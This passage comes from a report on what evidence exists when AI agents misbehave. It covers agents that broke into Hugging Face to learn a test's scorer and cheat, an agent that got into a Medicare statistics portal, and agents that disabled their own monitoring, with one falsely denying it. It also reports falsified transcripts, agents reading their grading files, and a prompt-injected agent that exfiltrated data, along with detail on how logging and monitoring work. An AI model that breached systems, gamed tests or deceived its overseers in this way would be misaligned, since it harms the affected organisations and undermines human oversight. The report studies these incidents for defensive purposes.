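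The records were much weaker evidence of who had done it and why. Hugging Face's account describes a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Investigators with access to OpenAI's transcripts later counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They drew this conclusion from the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

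The two companies' accounts also differ in places. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents first ran a command with full administrator rights on the Modal customer's sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. Hugging Face used logs from the sandbox itself, which may explain its earlier time. According to noze, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code), but OpenAI describes agents modifying a private repository and proposing a change, after which the branch was gone. Both statements can be true if the review looked only at what was left. Neither difference changes the overall story, but a reader with only one account wouldn't have known that these points were uncertain.

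### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their agreement covered seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and what reasoning they gave. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair.

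The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board. Instances of an unreleased research model made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, and instances of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat.

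The transcripts also show that activity had fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents had stopped at once, including all those that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs.

OpenAI selected the data, and the investigators could ask for more but couldn't search its systems themselves. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps in draft reports, OpenAI responded with a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. From this larger set, METR learned, only on the third visit, that a recurring label it had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

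METR tested how complete the collection was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board because many had pieces missing. This was a sensible check, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both. Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's log of the attack would be a stronger test, since OpenAI did not make that log.

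The transcripts also lacked exact times. They gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover these within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The estimates are adequate for showing that the attack grew quickly on 11 July, but Hugging Face's logs would be better evidence in a dispute over minutes.

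The investigators could not read all the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

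Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report, which says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Even so, a vendor's transcripts can be inaccurate without the vendor having altered them.

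OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it let METR quote no more than thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some drafting and editing decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

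Despite all this, METR's report is the best available evidence on how many agents took part and why. It discloses the restrictions, and several of its findings embarrass OpenAI. But the investigators were independent only in their analysis, because OpenAI made and kept the underlying record and chose which parts to give them.

### Files left in public

The security company HiddenLayer studied the attack without help from either side. The agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, and HiddenLayer detected two of the repositories through its monitoring. For *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), researchers listed 544 files in these repositories, retrieved 510, and analysed them without running any.

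The files confirmed that the agents had copied material from an earlier AI security test, including its feedback and a session transcript, which supports the account of agents trying to cheat. But the uploads covered less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours, many files were encrypted, and the initial break-in did not appear. HiddenLayer also cautions that it cannot independently prove where the files came from.

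HiddenLayer's researchers were struck by how repetitive the work was. The agents had built the same login method at least three times rather than reusing it. The researchers offered several explanations, such as limited memory or many copies of a model working in parallel, but could not choose between them. Judging by METR's later count, parallel copies seem to explain much of the repetition. As outsiders working from leftover files, the researchers could describe the tools in detail but could not say how many agents had made them.

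### The Medicare statistics portal

In a smaller incident in Australia, by contrast, the vendor informed the affected party. On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so OpenAI was again both vendor and deployer.

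OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency seems not to have noticed anything before then. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's security staff found it nearly 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

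Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the government made the incident public on 24 September and said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, added that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not mention the writing of files, which a forensic investigation was still examining. The government and OpenAI both said they had no evidence that patients' records had been accessed.

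OpenAI gave a fuller account privately, in an email to Services Australia on 10 September that ABC News later obtained. The company said the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server." OpenAI had thus conceded two weeks earlier that its agent had written at least one file. It remains unclear whether the agent wrote others and whether Albanese was referring to anything beyond the test file.

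Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that neither side had released logs of the agent's activity by 25 September. No finding from the portal's own logs appears to have been published since. If those logs survive, they could show when the agent's requests arrived and perhaps how much data the server returned. The server's disk might also still hold the test file or traces of it. But some of this evidence may have been lost in the delay. If the portal kept its access logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the relevant entries by late July, before OpenAI had documented the incident.

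Martin used a third kind of record, archived copies of the website. The portal's code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have had to get around any barrier to reach it. This weakens the claim of a break-in but doesn't rule it out. In its email, OpenAI described the model making the server carry out instructions, which is more than downloading data from an open page, and Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability. The archived code can show that anyone could reach the address, but it doesn't record what the agent sent there.

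*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that by 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force. Most of what the public knows about the agent's actions on the server still comes from OpenAI's own description.

### Three more disclosures

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Both cases happened inside OpenAI, so no affected party had logs to compare with the company's account.

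Anthropic also disclosed unintended actions by its agents in October. Outsiders again learned only what the vendor was willing to search for in its records and publish.

Unlike the other cases, the intrusions by Google's Gemini models happened during a test by an outside lab. The lab was the deployer, and if it ran the harness on its own machines, it could have had a transcript and a network log that Google did not write. Of all these cases, this one most resembles an ordinary business using another company's model.

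### What an affected party's logs can prove

If OpenAI had never come forward, Hugging Face could still have used its logs to show that somebody had broken in, when it happened, and which of its systems they had reached.

Such logs are less reliable for identifying the intruder. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox belonging to another company's customer, and they sent commands and results through public websites. When an attack is routed this way, the target's logs may show only the last system it passed through. Each company along the route could hold other evidence, and may not know that it matters.

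Affected parties also have to notice an incident. Hugging Face did so within days, but Services Australia appears not to have noticed until the vendor emailed it. Affected parties have their own interests too. A hosting company wants to reassure its users, and a government whose website had a security flaw may prefer to focus on the intruder. Nothing suggests that either falsified its evidence, but without the logs, an outsider has no more reason to accept an affected party's summary than the vendor's.

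Many of these incidents are a poor argument for monitoring by customers. Suppose a company using OpenAI's Codex in July 2026 had recorded everything it could: telemetry, programs on its machines and traffic at its network boundary. It would have had a good record of its own agents' work but no record of the attack, which ran between OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face and a few other outside services. It would not have seen the Medicare access either. The company could have contributed evidence only if the agents in these incidents had attacked it or passed through its systems.

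The incidents make a better case for good logs at any organisation with a public website, and for giving outside investigators access to vendors' records. Customers have more reason to monitor the agents they run themselves.

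## What a deployer can record from encrypted network traffic

A firm that wants its own record of the agents it runs can start with the log of the firewall at the edge of its network. The firm owns the firewall, the agent normally has no account on it, and the log doesn't depend on the harness working as documented. But almost all web traffic is encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which hides the content from everyone between the two ends, including the network's owner.

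### How TLS sets up a connection

When the billing agent runs its upload command at 14:05, the upload program looks up the website's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The program connects to that address and begins a handshake with the website. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) specifies the steps of this handshake.

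1. The program sends an opening message, the ClientHello, with a random number, the encryption methods it supports and its half of a key exchange. This message usually also contains the site's name in readable form, because one server may host many sites.
2. The site replies with its choice of method and its half of the key exchange. Both ends can now compute the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything from here on.
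3. The site sends its certificate, in which an organisation that the program trusts (a certificate authority) confirms that a certain public key belongs to the site. It also signs the handshake with the matching private key, so an impostor with a copied certificate would fail.
4. Each end sends a check value calculated over the whole handshake. If somebody altered an earlier message, the values don't match and the connection ends.
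5. The program sends customers.csv as a series of separately encrypted records.

The key exchange prevents an observer who saves every byte from reading the file. In a toy version, both ends openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The program secretly picks 3, raises 5 to the 3rd power to get 125, and sends 10, the remainder after dividing by 23. The site secretly picks 7 and sends 17, the remainder for 5 to the 7th power. The program then raises 17 to the 3rd power, and the site raises 10 to the 7th. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 14, from which they derive their keys. The observer has 5, 23, 10 and 17 but neither secret. Anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility with numbers this small, but the numbers in real exchanges are too large for that.

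Older versions of TLS allowed a key exchange in which anyone who later obtained the site's long-term private key could decrypt saved traffic. TLS 1.3 removed that option. If a customer complains weeks later, a firm can therefore read its stored TLS 1.3 traffic only if someone kept the keys for that session. Otherwise, the firm needs to have arranged access to the content before the connection took place.

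### What the firewall can still log

Suppose customers.csv is 2 MB and the checking site is csv-check.example. Without decrypting anything, the firewall could log that one of the firm's machines connected to csv-check.example at 14:05:12, sent 2.1 MB in three seconds and received 4 KB. TLS does not hide the length of the data, though either end can add padding to obscure it.

An engineer who read that entry the same afternoon would have good reason to investigate, because the firm has no business with the site, an upload so much larger than the reply suggests a file transfer, and the size is close to that of customers.csv. But the entry can't establish which file left the firm, because another file may have a similar size, and compression could have shrunk a larger one to 2.1 MB. It also identifies only the machine, not the program, so if engineers and agents share that machine, the firm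 needs records from the machine itself to tell them apart.

Metadata is much less useful when traffic goes to a destination the firm expects. The harness sends the conversation back to the model after each tool call, so an ordinary session produces a long series of growing uploads to the vendor. If the agent had displayed part of customers.csv, one of these uploads would have included that part, which would have been hard to detect from the upload's size. It would have been similarly hard to detect the agent pasting the file into a code-sharing site that the firm's engineers use all day.

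A newer addition to TLS, Encrypted Client Hello, can keep the site's name out of the firewall's entry. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies how the site's hosting provider publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The program uses this key to encrypt an inner opening message that contains the real site name. It also writes an outer opening message that contains only the provider's public name. If a large provider hosts csv-check.example alongside thousands of other sites, the firm would learn that 2.1 MB went to one of the provider's customers but not which one.

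An observer can sometimes still identify a site when Encrypted Client Hello hides its name. This is easy if the site has its own IP address or if the program looked up the name through unencrypted DNS. A firm can make its machines use its own DNS server and log the lookups, though a program with its own encrypted DNS service would bypass that log. Rescorla and colleagues say managed workplaces could also disable Encrypted Client Hello by policy, if the programs honour the setting, or intercept and decrypt the connections. Watching for use of Encrypted Client Hello wouldn't help much, because programs may send a dummy version of its encrypted field when they aren't using it.

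### Encrypted telemetry

People use "encrypted telemetry" for both a vendor's reports that the deployer cannot read and a deployer's records that the vendor cannot read.

A harness may send the vendor reports on its own operation. TLS hides their contents from the firewall, which can log only the vendor's address, the time and the volume. A firm that decrypts TLS on its own network can read the reports unless the harness has already encrypted them with the vendor's public key. The firm would then see only an unreadable block, like the encrypted reasoning that some models return. It can accept the vendor's description of the contents, turn the reports off or block their destination, although blocking may also disable the agent if model requests go to the same address. The volume is a weak check on the vendor's description. If the vendor says the harness reports only timings and error codes,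 but it sends 2 MB just after opening a 2 MB file, the firm should ask the vendor why.

The deployer can also encrypt its own logs with a key that the vendor doesn't have. It can then store copies anywhere, even in a cloud that the vendor runs, and the host can't read them. One sensible arrangement is to give the recording machine only a public key and keep the private key offline, so that an intruder who takes over the machine can't read the entries it has already encrypted.

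To be trustworthy, the deployer's encrypted log also needs signatures and copies in other places, because the host can delete the log and anybody with the public key can create a false entry that decrypts normally. If the deployer loses the private key, it can no longer read the log.

### Inspecting proxies and gateways

A firm is usually allowed to read the traffic of machines it owns, though privacy and employment laws in many countries require it to tell its staff and limit what it keeps. One way to read encrypted traffic is with an inspecting proxy, a relay that decrypts outgoing traffic.

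To set up an intercepting proxy, the firm creates its own certificate authority and configures the machines that run agents to trust it. When the upload program tries to reach csv-check.example, the proxy intercepts the connection. It opens a second connection to the real site, checks the site's certificate, and presents the program with a substitute signed by the firm's authority. The program accepts the substitute because its machine trusts that authority. The proxy can then decrypt the data from each side, record it, and encrypt it again for the other.

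A proxy also works against Encrypted Client Hello. The proxy writes its own opening message without the encrypted part. If the program trusts the proxy's certificate for the provider's public name, the program can retry without Encrypted Client Hello. According to Rescorla and colleagues, an eavesdropper whose certificate the program doesn't trust cannot trigger this retry.

A gateway is a server that the firm sets as the destination for model requests in the harness's settings. It forwards each request to the vendor over a separate TLS connection, and it needs no substitute certificate because the harness is configured to connect to it. The gateway can record the whole request, including the standing instructions, tool definitions and conversation, as well as the model's reply with its tool calls. If someone other than the vendor supplies the gateway, the vendor cannot omit entries from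 this record, though it could omit them from the exports and transcripts that its own software produces. Calls to tools that the agent reaches over the network can also go through a gateway.

A gateway records only what passes through it. In the billing example, the shell starts an ordinary upload program, which connects directly to the website. A model gateway would record the model's request for the command but not the transfer. The firm can close this gap by configuring the firewall to block all outbound traffic except through the gateway and the proxy.

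With both the gateway and the proxy in place before 14:05, the firm could answer most of the questions it could not answer from metadata. The gateway's log would contain the full upload command. The proxy's log would contain the request sent to csv-check.example two seconds later, including the uploaded data, and the site's reply with the line number. The firm could extract the file, compute its SHA-256 hash and compare it with the hash of customers.csv from that day's backup. A match would confirm that the agent had uploaded customers.csv, so the firm would know which customers to inform. If the agent had deleted the column of balances before uploading, the hashes would differ, but the firm could read the uploaded version and tell its customers that it did not include their balances. Neither log would show whether the site's operator had kept the file or passed it on.

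Some programs accept only a certificate, or a certificate authority, that their maker has built in. This practice, called certificate pinning, protects users against impostors but also prevents a deployer's proxy from inspecting the traffic. The deployer can exempt the program from inspection and record only metadata, or refuse to use it. If a vendor that pins its certificates lets customers route model requests through a gateway, they can still record the most important content. Other programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and fail until someone adds the deployer's. An agent that encounters this failure may try to fix it by turning off certificate checks, so the deployer should set up these lists in advance.

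Inspection also makes the firm's network less secure. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to the firm's machines. Programs on those machines no longer check the real sites' certificates, so if the proxy checks them poorly, every connection is exposed. The proxy's log contains passwords, access keys and, in this case, a second copy of the file whose loss the firm is investigating. The firm can reduce these risks by inspecting only the machines that agents use and by storing hashes of large uploads instead of the uploads. A hash would identify an unchanged customers.csv, but it would be little help if the agent had edited the file first.

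None of this works for agents and tools that run on the vendor's servers, because their traffic never crosses the deployer's network and the deployer cannot install a certificate on those servers. If an agent on the deployer's machines had the vendor fetch a web page, a gateway would record the vendor's report of the fetch but not the traffic between the vendor and the website.

### Why a saved session does not convince outsiders

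Suppose the proxy's record shows that the agent uploaded the details of 4,000 customers, but the firm tells a regulator it was only 40. The firm could back this up with a complete saved session, including the keys, and the regulator couldn't tell whether it was genuine. In the toy example, both ends hold the number 14, and either could use it to encrypt a shorter file just as validly as the original. The site's signature doesn't help because it covers only the handshake, not the data that follows. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a session to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited.

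A gateway's log has the same weakness. If the vendor denied that its model had requested the upload, the firm's saved session would not prove otherwise to a court. Websites and vendors could solve the problem by signing what they send. However, Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) object in *DECO* that those websites and vendors would then decide which data their users could prove anything about.

DECO and TLSNotary instead bring a third party, often called a notary, into the connection. TLSNotary, the older of the two, began with a post on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three ways to involve a third party: joint computation, traffic forwarding, and secure hardware.

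In a joint computation, the firm and the notary each hold part of the client's secret. In the toy example, the program's secret was 3. Now the firm picks 1 and the notary picks 2. The firm computes 5 to the 1st power, which is 5, and the notary computes 5 squared, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. They multiply these results and send the site 10, the same number the program would have sent alone, so the exchange looks the same from the site's side. The site again replies with 17. The firm raises 17 to the power of its secret and keeps the result, 17, while the notary squares 17 and keeps the remainder, 13. Multiplying 17 by 13 and dividing by 23 would leave 14, the number from which the site derives its keys, but neither party tells the other its factor.

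The firm and the notary encrypt the request together using secure multi-party computation, a way to calculate a joint result from private inputs, so neither holds the whole key. The firm has to commit to the encrypted reply before it is able to forge one. The notary doesn't learn the content of the exchange, but signs a statement about it that others can check later.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a forwarding mode in which the firm holds the keys as usual but connects to the website through the notary, which saves the encrypted traffic. Afterwards the firm shows that its keys belong to the handshake the notary forwarded, using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The firm can't substitute other data, because the notary already has the encrypted version. This mode assumes that nobody has redirected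 the notary's connection to a fake site. The connection also reaches the website from the notary's address, which the website may block if it belongs to a data centre.

Both modes let the firm reveal part of an exchange and hide the rest, such as customers' addresses. Zhang and colleagues point out that somebody could abuse this by quoting out of context. If the checking site had replied that it received 4,000 rows and found errors in 40, the firm could reveal only the number 40, without showing that it referred to errors. DECO therefore also requires the firm to prove where in the reply the revealed passage appeared.

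### What a notary costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply. The tests used the network speeds and delays listed in TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026).

| Simulated connection | Joint computation | Forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Home cable, 20 megabits per second, 20 ms delay | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 5G mobile, 30 megabits per second, 30 ms delay | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
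| Fibre, 100 megabits per second, 15 ms delay | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

The joint computation is slow mainly because the firm must send the notary about 30 MB of preparatory data, even for the smallest request. An agent making 100 such requests in a session would spend six minutes on them over fibre and 24 minutes over cable.

These tests used small requests, but the billing agent's request contained customers.csv, a 2 MB file. Zhang and colleagues measured how DECO's running time grows with request size. With both parties' servers in the same region, the joint handshake took 0.37 seconds and a 2 KB request took another 0.2 seconds. With one server in Ohio and the other in Oregon, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 9.1 seconds, not counting preparation. If the time kept growing at the same rate, customers.csv would take about three and a half minutes in the same region and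 two and a half hours between Ohio and Oregon. The proofs for three sample applications took another 4 to 13 seconds to generate and far less than a second to check. DECO is from 2019 and newer software is probably faster, but joint encryption is a poor way to record large uploads.

Zhang and colleagues built their joint handshake only for the older TLS 1.2, although they expected similar speeds with TLS 1.3. TLSNotary's forwarding mode also relies on a TLS 1.2 calculation, and an undated roadmap from PSE, the research group behind the project, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused. Neither would work with a site that accepts only TLS 1.3.

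The notary also has to take part during the session, because according to TLSNotary no witness can join after it has ended. Nobody at the billing firm knew at 14:05 that this session would matter, so the firm would have had to involve a notary in every connection its agents made. An outsider must then trust that the notary didn't help the firm invent the session. The firm could ask several independent notaries for separate statements, or the outsider could act as the notary, but a regulator is unlikely to take part in every upload.

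Secure hardware is faster than notary-style proofs. According to TLSNotary, the payment service Peer cut the time for its checks from about 30 seconds to less than one by moving them from notary-style proofs to protected machines in Amazon's cloud. Outsiders then have to trust the hardware and the company that vouches for it. TLSNotary would like Peer to return, but concedes that the switch is defensible for some applications.

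For deployers, notaries make most sense for short exchanges that someone is likely to dispute. After the complaint, for example, the billing firm might ask the website to delete customers.csv and have a notary witness the page that confirms the deletion. The customers would have good evidence of what the page said, but not that the file was deleted. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes notaries for agents' calls to remote services, which could include calls to a vendor's model. Notaries are harder to use if an outside routing service assembles the agent's requests. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing notary methods would let that service read the data, fail to support the way it builds requests, or require proofs that take a great deal of computation.

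### Signed agent requests

A website can get lasting evidence of who sent a request, without a notary, if the sender signs the request. HTTP Message Signatures, a web standard from 2024, defines how to sign chosen parts of a request. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for automated programs, builds on it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version, in which the agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request includes that address, a signature, a list of the signed parts, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can log the web address as the sender's identity.

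The private key stays with the signer, so the website could not have forged the signature, whereas it could have forged a saved TLS session. If the website keeps the signed parts of the request and the public key, it can show them to a regulator months later. It needs its own copy of the public key because providers replace their keys and remove the old ones.

How much the signature proves depends on what it covers. If it covers only the site's name, which is the minimum, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Signers can also cover the request type, the path and a hash of the content. The draft makes the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but for an upload the hash is the most useful part. If the hash was signed, an investigator could later use the website's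 log to check whether a given copy of customers.csv was the file in the 14:05 request, even if the site had deleted its own copy.

The signed ChatGPT request that Willison examined had no content hash, but it included a one-time number, which a website can use to reject copies of the request. Website operators may not have to check such signatures themselves. OpenAI says Akamai and Cloudflare, which handle traffic for many websites, verify its browser's signatures automatically.

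A signature made with OpenAI's key identifies OpenAI, not the customer the agent was working for. The draft allows several signatures on one request, so a deployer's gateway could add its own. In the billing example, the request would have had no signature, because the agent used an ordinary upload program. The firm could have its inspecting proxy sign everything its agents send, which would help websites report problems to the right company.

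Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They designed the system for honest senders who want websites to recognise them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face from another company's sandbox had no reason to sign their requests, so a missing signature isn't evidence that a request came from a person. Signatures might have been more useful in the Medicare portal case. If OpenAI had signed that agent's requests, Services Australia could have traced them to the company from its own logs, provided it had kept the signatures and someone had checked them.

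## What endpoint monitoring can record

The firewall's entry for the 14:05 upload identifies the machine that sent the data but not the program. The machine's operating system can show which program it was. If the firm uses its own software to log program starts, opened files and connections on that machine, it has a record that neither the harness nor the agent's vendor wrote.

### Processes, files and connections

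A process is a running copy of a program. The operating system gives each process a number and an account that determines what it may do, and keeps track of its parent, the process that started it. On Linux, starting a program usually takes two system calls. The first copies the parent process, and the second replaces the copy's program with a new one. A firm that logs both calls can draw a tree with the harness at the top and everything the agent started, directly or indirectly, below it.

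To read customers.csv, the upload program asks the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open the file by name. The kernel returns a number that stands for the open file, and the program's later read requests identify the file only by that number. Monitoring software therefore has to track which number belongs to which file, or log only the opening. Network connections work similarly.

Suppose the engineer's account is called dana and the harness is process 3980. The firm's log of the upload might look like this:

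| Time | Process | Parent | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10.2 | 4127, sh (the shell) | 3980, harness | dana | Starts; command line names customers.csv and csv-check.example |
| 14:05:10.3 | 4128, curl (the upload program) | 4127, sh | dana | Starts |
| 14:05:10.3 | 4128, curl | 4127, sh | dana | Opens /srv/billing/customers.csv for reading |
| 14:05:12.0 | 4128, curl | 4127, sh | dana | Connects to 203.0.113.20, port 443 |
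| 14:05:15.1 | 4128, curl | 4127, sh | dana | Ends with exit code 0 (success) |

The firewall could log only the connection, but the endpoint log records the same process opening customers.csv before it connects to the site. This doesn't prove that the file left the firm, because curl encrypts the data before handing it to the kernel, and a process can open one file and send something else. If curl opened no other file of that size, though, these events together with the 2.1 MB transfer in the firewall log are strong evidence that it sent customers.csv.

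If the firm's own test script had sent the file, the log would contain the same events, with the script as an extra level in the process tree.

### eBPF and commercial products

Linux has long had an audit system that logs system calls. Newer monitoring tools often use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel itself. *eBPF Documentation* describes how it works. A developer picks a hook, such as the system call that opens files, and loads a program for it. The kernel checks that whoever loads the program has the necessary privileges, that the program will finish, and that it won't read memory outside its bounds. The kernel then translates the program into machine code and runs it each time any process reaches the hook. The program can record the process number and file name in a shared data structure, from which a program outside the kernel collects them.

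These checks prevent a faulty monitor from crashing the machine, but they don't cover what the monitor is for, so the firm still has to decide whom it trusts to load one.

Companies that don't want to build their own monitor can buy an endpoint detection and response product, which collects similar data to find intruders. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents* lists what its Defender product stores when a process starts: the time, the machine, the full command line, the account, the logon session and a hash of the program file. Defender also stores the process that started the new one and the name of that process's parent. For the upload, a single entry could link curl to the shell and the shell to the harness. If a test script ran in between, an investigator would have to join several entries.

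In June 2026, Microsoft added features for AI agents to Defender. According to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026), a preview version finds more than 20 kinds of local agent, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Security staff can look up which agents approve their own actions automatically and match agents' activity to process, file and network records.

Alerts from these products are harder to interpret than the events behind them. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* reports that agents trigger leads for its threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate of people. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of that year and concludes that agents have become the leading source of risky behaviour on company machines. That conclusion is too strong, because a lead is only an unconfirmed reason to investigate, and detection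 rules that treat a burst of shell commands as suspicious would flag agents doing ordinary work. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells protection against agents.

### Matching model traffic to system events

The log above doesn't include what the engineer asked for or what the model replied. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source monitor that records both the exchanges with the model and the activity on the system, and matches them.

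AgentSight uses eBPF to place hooks in encryption libraries and in the kernel. The library hooks are on the functions that programs call to send and receive data over TLS, such as those in OpenSSL. There, AgentSight can copy the harness's requests before they are encrypted and the replies after they are decrypted, so it doesn't need an inspecting proxy or a substitute certificate. The kernel hooks cover program starts, opened files and connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendants.

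A separate program then matches model replies to events by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether names in the reply, such as files, web addresses or commands, reappear in the system call. If the model's reply arrived at 14:05:10.0, the shell would start within the time window. Curl would connect two seconds after the reply, outside the window, but it descends from the harness, and its command line repeats the file and site names from the reply. AgentSight then sends the matched events to a second language model, which looks for suspicious activity and explains its conclusion.

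Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated an attack as highly likely because the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight traced the waste to that error. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and 3,153 merged events showed them waiting for one another and competing for locked files.

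These cases show that the matching can work, but three hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate the rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The second model is also a weak point, because it reads text an attacker may have written. A firm that wants evidence should keep the matched events and treat the model's verdict as a suggestion about where to look.

The monitor slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it was exploring a project, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling. The paper's claim of less than 3% is true of the average, 2.9%, but not of the first two tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without. Agents' running times vary a lot even without a monitor, so the figures for the first two tasks could be mostly noise.

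AgentSight would appeal to the billing firm mainly because it makes a copy of the conversation with the model that doesn't come from the vendor. But if the vendor returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, the block stays encrypted after TLS is removed. A harness with its own encryption code may also need different hooks.

### Larger tests in 2026

In *AgentSpy* (2026), Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues tested system-level monitoring on many more runs. They ran each agent in a fresh virtual machine and logged the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it started. They analysed the logs with fixed rules instead of a second language model.

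One experiment used the Codex harness to run 77 tasks three times with each of three models. The analysis covered the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of these, the agent did something unrelated to the task that didn't affect the test results. The most common problem, in eight combinations, was contacting an irrelevant outside service. In six combinations, all with the same model, the agent read the files used to grade it.

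Their logs also show that one action in a transcript can involve many network connections. One agent checked some references by running a few lines of code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The transcript contained one action, but the system log contained 35 connections to Crossref.

A second experiment tested whether rules could catch malicious add-ons. Bühler and colleagues chose five attacks, such as stealing data and destroying files, and ran each five times with the instruction that triggered it and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 triggered runs, and the rules flagged 14 of them. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses were the same attack, in which a script added an outside address to the settings of Git, a tool for managing code, so that the agent might later send code there.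 The agent was allowed to change the settings file, and the script used no network. A full log of file writes would include the change, but no general rule could distinguish it from normal work.

Monitoring made no statistically significant difference to running times in any of 12 comparisons, but with ten runs on each side, the test could detect only large slowdowns. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, so a firm probably wouldn't notice a delay of a few per cent.

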